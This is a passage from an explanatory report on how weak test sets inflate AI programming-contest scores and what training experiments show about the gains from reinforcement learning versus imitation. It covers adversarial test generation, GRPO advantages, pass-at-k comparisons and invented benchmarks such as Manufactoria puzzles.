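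Tests that accept a few percent of wrong programs are least reliable on hard problems, where most programs are wrong. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 8 percent of the wrong ones. If a model writes 100 programs and 50 are correct, 4 wrong ones also pass. If only 2 are correct, about 8 wrong ones pass, so about four-fifths of the accepted programs are wrong. A model's first apparent success on a very hard problem therefore needs stronger tests than another success on an easy one. The same problem affects outcome rewards in training, where a model makes many attempts at problems it can rarely solve.

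### Hacks, by people and by machines

Codeforces strengthens its tests by letting contestants "hack" one another's accepted programs, which means submitting inputs meant to break them. If a hack works, the program fails and Codeforces adds the input to the final tests, so later programs with the same flaw fail too. Before the round, expert testers also try to get wrong and slow programs past the setters' tests. These checks are a good reason to trust a Codeforces verdict more than one from a generated test set. Hacking probably helps least on the hardest problems, because few people submit programs for others to attack.

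For *AetherCode*, experts wrote inputs of this kind by hand. CodeHacker automates the work with an AI agent, which reads a wrong program, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected flaw, and writes code that produces an input large or unusual enough to break it. For instance, some programs compare long strings by a short numerical fingerprint, and CodeHacker can construct two different strings with the same fingerprint. Few programs in the study used fingerprints, but CodeHacker broke all of those it attacked this way.

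DeepSeek-V3.2 found inputs that broke 65 percent of the programs it attacked, but only 24 percent with its reasoning switched off. When Shi and colleagues added the successful hacks to the tests for 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, the tests caught about 96 percent of wrong programs, up from about 85 percent.

They then retested several models with the stronger tests. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 83.3 to 81.6 percent, and that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0 to 47.5 percent. GPT-5 mini overtook Gemini 3 Flash, which had been 0.2 points ahead. Weak tests had therefore raised these scores by 2 to 4 points, which is too little to explain the large gains of reasoning models but enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

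A contestant who has to invent tests before submitting faces the same difficulty. Li, Sun and colleagues tried GrandCode on 50 problems. Codeforces rejected eight programs that had passed GrandCode's own basic tests, but only two after GrandCode added harder tests. Two failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 14 percent.

The harder tests included inputs on which two candidate programs disagreed and inputs intended to make a single program fail. For the second kind, a model trained on pairs of correct and faulty programs read each candidate and looked for such an input.

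GrandCode solved the last two problems only after using the judge's rejections to generate more tests. In a contest, each rejection would have reduced its score. Its own tests can also miss errors in ways that more computation can't easily fix. Comparing candidate programs doesn't reveal an error they all share, and the slow program that supplies trusted answers works only on small inputs. For large inputs, GrandCode sometimes uses a program that the judge rejected as too slow, assuming its answers are correct.

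### Guesses that nobody proves

A correct program doesn't show that its author knows why it works. In Colouring Game, a person or a model can notice the cycle of 34 values and submit a program that relies on it without knowing why the pattern should continue. GrandCode tests its hypotheses on small inputs, but this doesn't prove them.

Small cases can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41. In Colouring Game, rows of up to 30 cells are too short to show a cycle of 34, and the first values include exceptions to it. Brute force covers only small cases, while the hidden tests can include rows of 500,000 cells.

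Guessing is still sensible in a contest. The setters guarantee that some program solves the problem within the limits, so a simple rule that holds for thousands of small cases has a good chance of being the intended one. A wrong guess usually brings little penalty. Someone working on an open research question has no such guarantee and no judge who already knows the answer.

Human contestants also guess, and their accepted programs are no better evidence of a proof than a model's. But a model with a terminal can propose and test many more rules in five hours than a person can.

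A rule that a model discovers by experiment may still be new to it. The model may never have seen the problem before, and the rule is specific to that problem even if the search method was standard. But acceptance only shows that the program gave correct answers on the hidden tests within the time limit. Programming contests don't ask for proofs, so researchers would have to request and grade one to find out whether the model could also justify its rule.

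## What training experiments show about reinforcement learning

Contest scores and rejected programs come from finished models, so they can't show how much of a model's ability came from reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers have to change the training and compare the results. Several teams have done this with contest problems, and others with mathematics or with programming puzzles invented for the purpose. Nearly all used models much smaller than the ones that win contests.

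### How a group of attempts changes the model

Most of these experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and the training system compares each attempt with the rest of the group. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage A of attempt i, where r stands for its reward:

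A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage generally causes a larger change.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

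If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0, and so is their mean. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this effectively removes from training the problems a model would learn the most from.

A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6 percent. Training with pass-or-fail rewards therefore acts mostly on problems the model already solves some of the time.

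Learning from these problems can still help with harder ones. Suppose that, in the group with four passes, the model checked its program on small inputs in four attempts, and three of those passed. Only one of the other 12 passed. The attempts with a check then have an average advantage of about +1.2, and the others about −0.4. Training therefore makes checking more common even though no one rewarded it directly, and the model may then also check its programs on problems it has never solved.

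### NVIDIA's comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning

Ficek and colleagues measured how each training stage affected Nano-CC, the smaller of their two contest models, which has 30 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger reasoning model, and then applied GRPO. The table gives the percentage of points it earned or problems it solved with one attempt per problem.

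| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| After imitation | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

Imitation produced about nine-tenths or more of the total gain on each test. Reinforcement learning on the starting model, without any imitation, raised its IOI score only to 24.9 percent after 30 steps. The score after 30 steps was 43.0 percent when reinforcement learning began from a model that had already been trained on one pass through the worked solutions.

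Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were small partly because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and partly because a single reward at the end of a very long attempt gives little information about which steps were good.

The amount of training probably matters too. The researchers chose the version of the model from step 39 of reinforcement learning, when it had made about 40,000 attempts. In the imitation stage, it had gone through 1.2 million worked solutions three times. The 40,000 attempts came in 2,496 groups, each on a single problem. The training set had 2,847 problems, so most of them came up once or not at all, and a problem that the model solved once in 1,000 attempts had almost no chance of contributing. The experiment therefore compares a small amount of reinforcement learning with a large amount of imitation, and a longer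 run might have added more.

According to Yang and colleagues, NVIDIA had also given the starting model earlier training of this general kind after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Yang and colleagues built Nemotron-Cascade 2 from the same pretrained model by combining imitation, several stages of reinforcement learning and further copying from their own intermediate models. In the tests by Ficek and colleagues, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored lower on the IOI problems than Nano-CC had after imitation alone. But the two models had different teachers and data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

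Imitation also passes on what the teacher learned through reinforcement learning. Nano-CC's teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 55.3 percent on the IOI problems and 69.5 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro. After imitation, Nano-CC came close to the first score and slightly exceeded the second. The experiment shows that a small model learns much more efficiently by copying a strong model's reasoning than by finding it through trial and error, but it doesn't show how the first strong model could have learned to reason without trial and error.

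The model that NVIDIA entered at IOI 2026 is a similar case. Ficek and colleagues gave it no reinforcement learning on contest problems, because they lacked the computing power to do so for a model with 550 billion parameters. However, they started from a version that NVIDIA had already trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and then trained it to imitate GLM-5.2, another reasoning model. Its live score therefore depended on reinforcement learning at least in its own earlier training and in GLM-5.2's.

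### Reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning versions

Zheng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench Pro to compare DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance with reasoning switched on and off.

R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points higher than V3's in combinatorics and around 700 points higher on segment trees. The gains were small on game theory, greedy, ad-hoc and constructive problems, which are all observation-heavy. The gain in game theory was almost the smallest of any type, and Claude did slightly worse there with reasoning than without.

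Differences between two models' ratings are better evidence than the ratings themselves. The Elo formula tends to overrate models on types with hard problems, but this would shrink the gap between two models by about the same proportion for every type, so it can't explain why R1 gained so much more in combinatorics than in game theory. The game theory gain is uncertain by a few hundred points because there are so few problems of that type, but this uncertainty is much smaller than the difference between the two gains.

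Zheng and colleagues chose the pairs to isolate the effect of reasoning, but neither pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 averaged 16,716 tokens per problem and V3 averaged 1,020, so R1 had both different training and far more computation. Comparing the two Claude settings shows what longer reasoning adds to a model, but not the effect of the training that made it possible. R1's lead also depends on which non-reasoning model it is compared with. Its overall rating was 1442, compared with 557 for V3 and 984 for a March 2025 version of V3, which Zheng and colleagues also class as non-reasoning. Using the March version cuts R1's lead by about half.

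Zheng and colleagues did not settle whether long reasoning is inherently of little use on observation-heavy problems or helps only once a model is strong enough. OpenAI's system solved very hard observation-heavy problems at the 2026 AtCoder final, which favours the second possibility. No one appears to have repeated the comparison by problem type with a matched pair of newer models.

### How o3 came to check its own programs

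OpenAI gives reinforcement learning a larger role in its account of o3. It says the model learned in training to check a fast program against a slow one. In an example from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3 made ten random strings of one to four letters and compared the two programs' answers in up to 30 cases, and the answers agreed every time.

An outcome reward could plausibly produce this habit, because checking catches mistakes and attempts with fewer mistakes pass more often. Training then makes checking more likely, as in the example of the 16 attempts. OpenAI had trained o1 to write and run code, so the tool for checking was already available.

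However, the example doesn't show that o3 invented the method. Human contestants routinely test programs this way and explain it in online tutorials, so the pretraining data could have included many descriptions of it. Reinforcement learning may have made the model regularly use a technique it had already learned but rarely used. Researchers could test this by counting how often the model wrote such checks before and after the training, but OpenAI has not published those counts. It also has not separated the effect of o3's extra reinforcement learning from other differences between o3 and o1.

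Yue and colleagues found a simpler form of self-checking in a model with no reinforcement learning. They asked a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. When its calculation gave a negative number, the model wrote that this was impossible, looked for the error and tried another approach until it reached the right answer, 73.

### The case that training only makes existing abilities more reliable

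Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They test this by giving the model many attempts before and after training. With one attempt, the trained model nearly always does better than the starting model. If the starting model catches up when both get 256 or 1,024 attempts, it could already solve the problems, but less often.

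In mathematics, the starting models caught up with the trained ones when both were given many attempts per problem, and usually overtook them. In one run, a model solved 9.9 percent of its training problems with one attempt before training and 42.5 percent after. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.2 percent before training and 64.3 percent after.

For code, Yue and colleagues tested CodeR1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems, mainly on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench. They also tested DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, on LiveCodeBench. The results followed the same pattern as in mathematics.

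On one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems with individually listed results, the starting model solved 23 and CodeR1 solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so training added one problem to those the model could solve and removed four. That difference could easily be luck, but the large overlap supports the view that CodeR1 had mostly become more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve.

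Code is a better subject for this test than mathematics, because a wrong program rarely passes every test case, while a wrong calculation can end in the right number. For example, Yue and colleagues present the answer about the town as correct reasoning, but the model writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024 and 805 where it should be 905, and the two errors cancel out.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on contest code. They trained one copy of a pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems, each for 200 steps of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 377 CodeContests problems that each model solved.

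| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| 16 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| 64 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| 256 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| 1,024 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |

After training on mathematics and code, the model solved almost as many problems with one attempt as it had with four before. But with 256 attempts or more, the starting model solved more. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 22 problems that the trained model didn't, and the trained model solved 12 that the starting model didn't. A split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the results are weak evidence that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, but stronger evidence that it didn't widen that range much.

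### How a model can lose solutions

Cheng and colleagues explain such losses by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training makes the model more likely to use strategies that worked on the training problems, even on similar-looking problems, including some where they fail.

Suppose that, on problems about editing strings, a model tries dynamic programming in 90 percent of its attempts and works from the end of the string in the other 10 percent. If most of the training problems call for dynamic programming, training might reduce the share of attempts that work from the end to 0.1 percent. The model's average score would rise. But on a problem like Backspace, where dynamic programming is too slow, its chance of trying the right strategy at least once in 256 attempts would fall from near certainty to 23 percent.

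Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes by having a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. They compared 16 answers per question from the starting model with 16 from the copy trained only on mathematics. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls on programming questions. A model that already relies on familiar templates would then be using fewer of them.

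But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. One programming task was to find places where one pattern occurs close to another. The starting model always compared every pair of places, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster.

This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it may seem. If the starting model used a strategy in 4 percent of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would contain no example of it about half the time. Binary search is also a textbook method that the starting model had certainly learned. The training made the model more likely to apply it in the right place, which improved its contest skill without giving it a new method.

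### Experiments in which more problems became solvable

Other experiments found that training did increase the number of solvable problems. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports one in competitive programming that compared a model trained by imitation with later versions of the same model. Reinforcement learning on checking solutions improved individual attempts but did not make more problems solvable. After further reinforcement learning on writing solutions, the model solved about 73 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, still substantially more than the imitation-trained version.

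The paper suggests that contest programming gives a richer training signal than mathematics and allows more kinds of solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found no such growth on programming problems. The studies used different starting models, training problems and lengths of training, any of which could explain the different results.

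*AuXSpec* (2026) found an even clearer increase in a related task. Its models write program specifications, which are precise, checkable statements of what a program's output must satisfy. With 256 attempts per problem, the version trained only by imitation solved 85.7 percent of the problems, and the version with reinforcement learning solved 96.3 percent. The version with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the imitation-only version didn't, and missed only one that the imitation-only version solved. Chance can't explain such a lopsided result, but writing a specification is different from solving a contest problem and may not require finding an algorithm.

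Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the lack of signal from problems a model always fails. They used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave each one 256 attempts at each mathematics problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. They then chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions to them, and continued with ordinary GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times.

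The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. A few examples were therefore enough to make more problems usable for reinforcement learning. But the first successful ideas came from the teacher, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can find them by itself.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible program some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in two. In one sense the model could already solve the problem, but a contest system would have had almost no chance of finding the solution before training, since even o1-ioi wrote only 10,000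 programs per subtask.

### Invented programming tasks

A cleaner test uses tasks that can't have appeared in a model's pretraining data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called DELTA for this purpose. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A factory can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot along different paths depending on the colour it removed. The original solutions existed only as pictures, and Sun and colleagues invented new puzzles and a new programming language for the factories.

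In the main experiment, the factory had to accept exactly those robots whose tape contained a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles each used a different sequence. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward failed, as the formula predicts, because there were no successes to learn from.

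Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. Differences in these scores give GRPO a training signal. If 4 of 16 programs pass half the tests and the rest pass none, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the four had passed every test. After about 100 steps the partial scores stopped rising, and almost no program passed every test.

At that point the researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly until the model solved nearly every test puzzle. Such a late rise is plausible because each step included 768 attempts, so even at a success rate of 0.1 percent, about half the steps would contain at least one success. The training also went through each puzzle about 29 times in that period, whereas NVIDIA's run had not completed a single pass through its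 training problems.

This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not previously do with any realistic number of attempts. No teacher showed it a solution. But what it learned resembles a template, because all the puzzles in the family require the same kind of factory, and a model that has found a general design for one sequence can adapt it to the others. The experiment shows that a model can discover such a template by trial and error, given hundreds of similar puzzles and partial credit. A contestant facing an observation-heavy problem has only that problem to work on, and usually gets no credit for coming close.

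The method also failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial scores rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Training first on other puzzles helped only if they were related. Pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the main family, but equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not.

Contest problems allow partial credit too, since a program can pass some of the tests. *RefineRL* (2026) trains 4-billion-parameter models on 4,500 contest problems, with a reward based on how many tests a program passes before its first failure. This lets the models learn from problems they can't yet solve, but it can also reward an approach that doesn't lead to a full solution. For Backspace, the program that tries every combination would earn credit on the short strings, but improving it would never lead to the solution that works from the end.

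Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 basic tasks, each with one complication, such as a rotating box or gravity. Afterwards it solved 70 to 85 percent of new basic tasks but less than 10 percent of hard ones. Its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent on tasks that combined two complications it had seen only separately.

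The model still failed almost completely on tasks that required a different kind of solution, such as those where a special starting position makes the ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to combine known parts but not to find new principles. However, a fully accurate simulation should handle a repeating path like any other, so numerical errors in the model's programs could explain some of these failures.

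Cheng and colleagues later tested their own models on the bouncing-ball tasks. Training on mathematics and code had raised the single-attempt score on CodeContests from about 20 to 32 percent, but the score on the bouncing-ball tasks stayed at 11.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on ordinary contest problems thus improved performance on other contest problems but not on an unfamiliar kind of program. The models had 4 and 14 billion parameters, and no one appears to have run a similar experiment on a system as strong as the one that won the AtCoder final.
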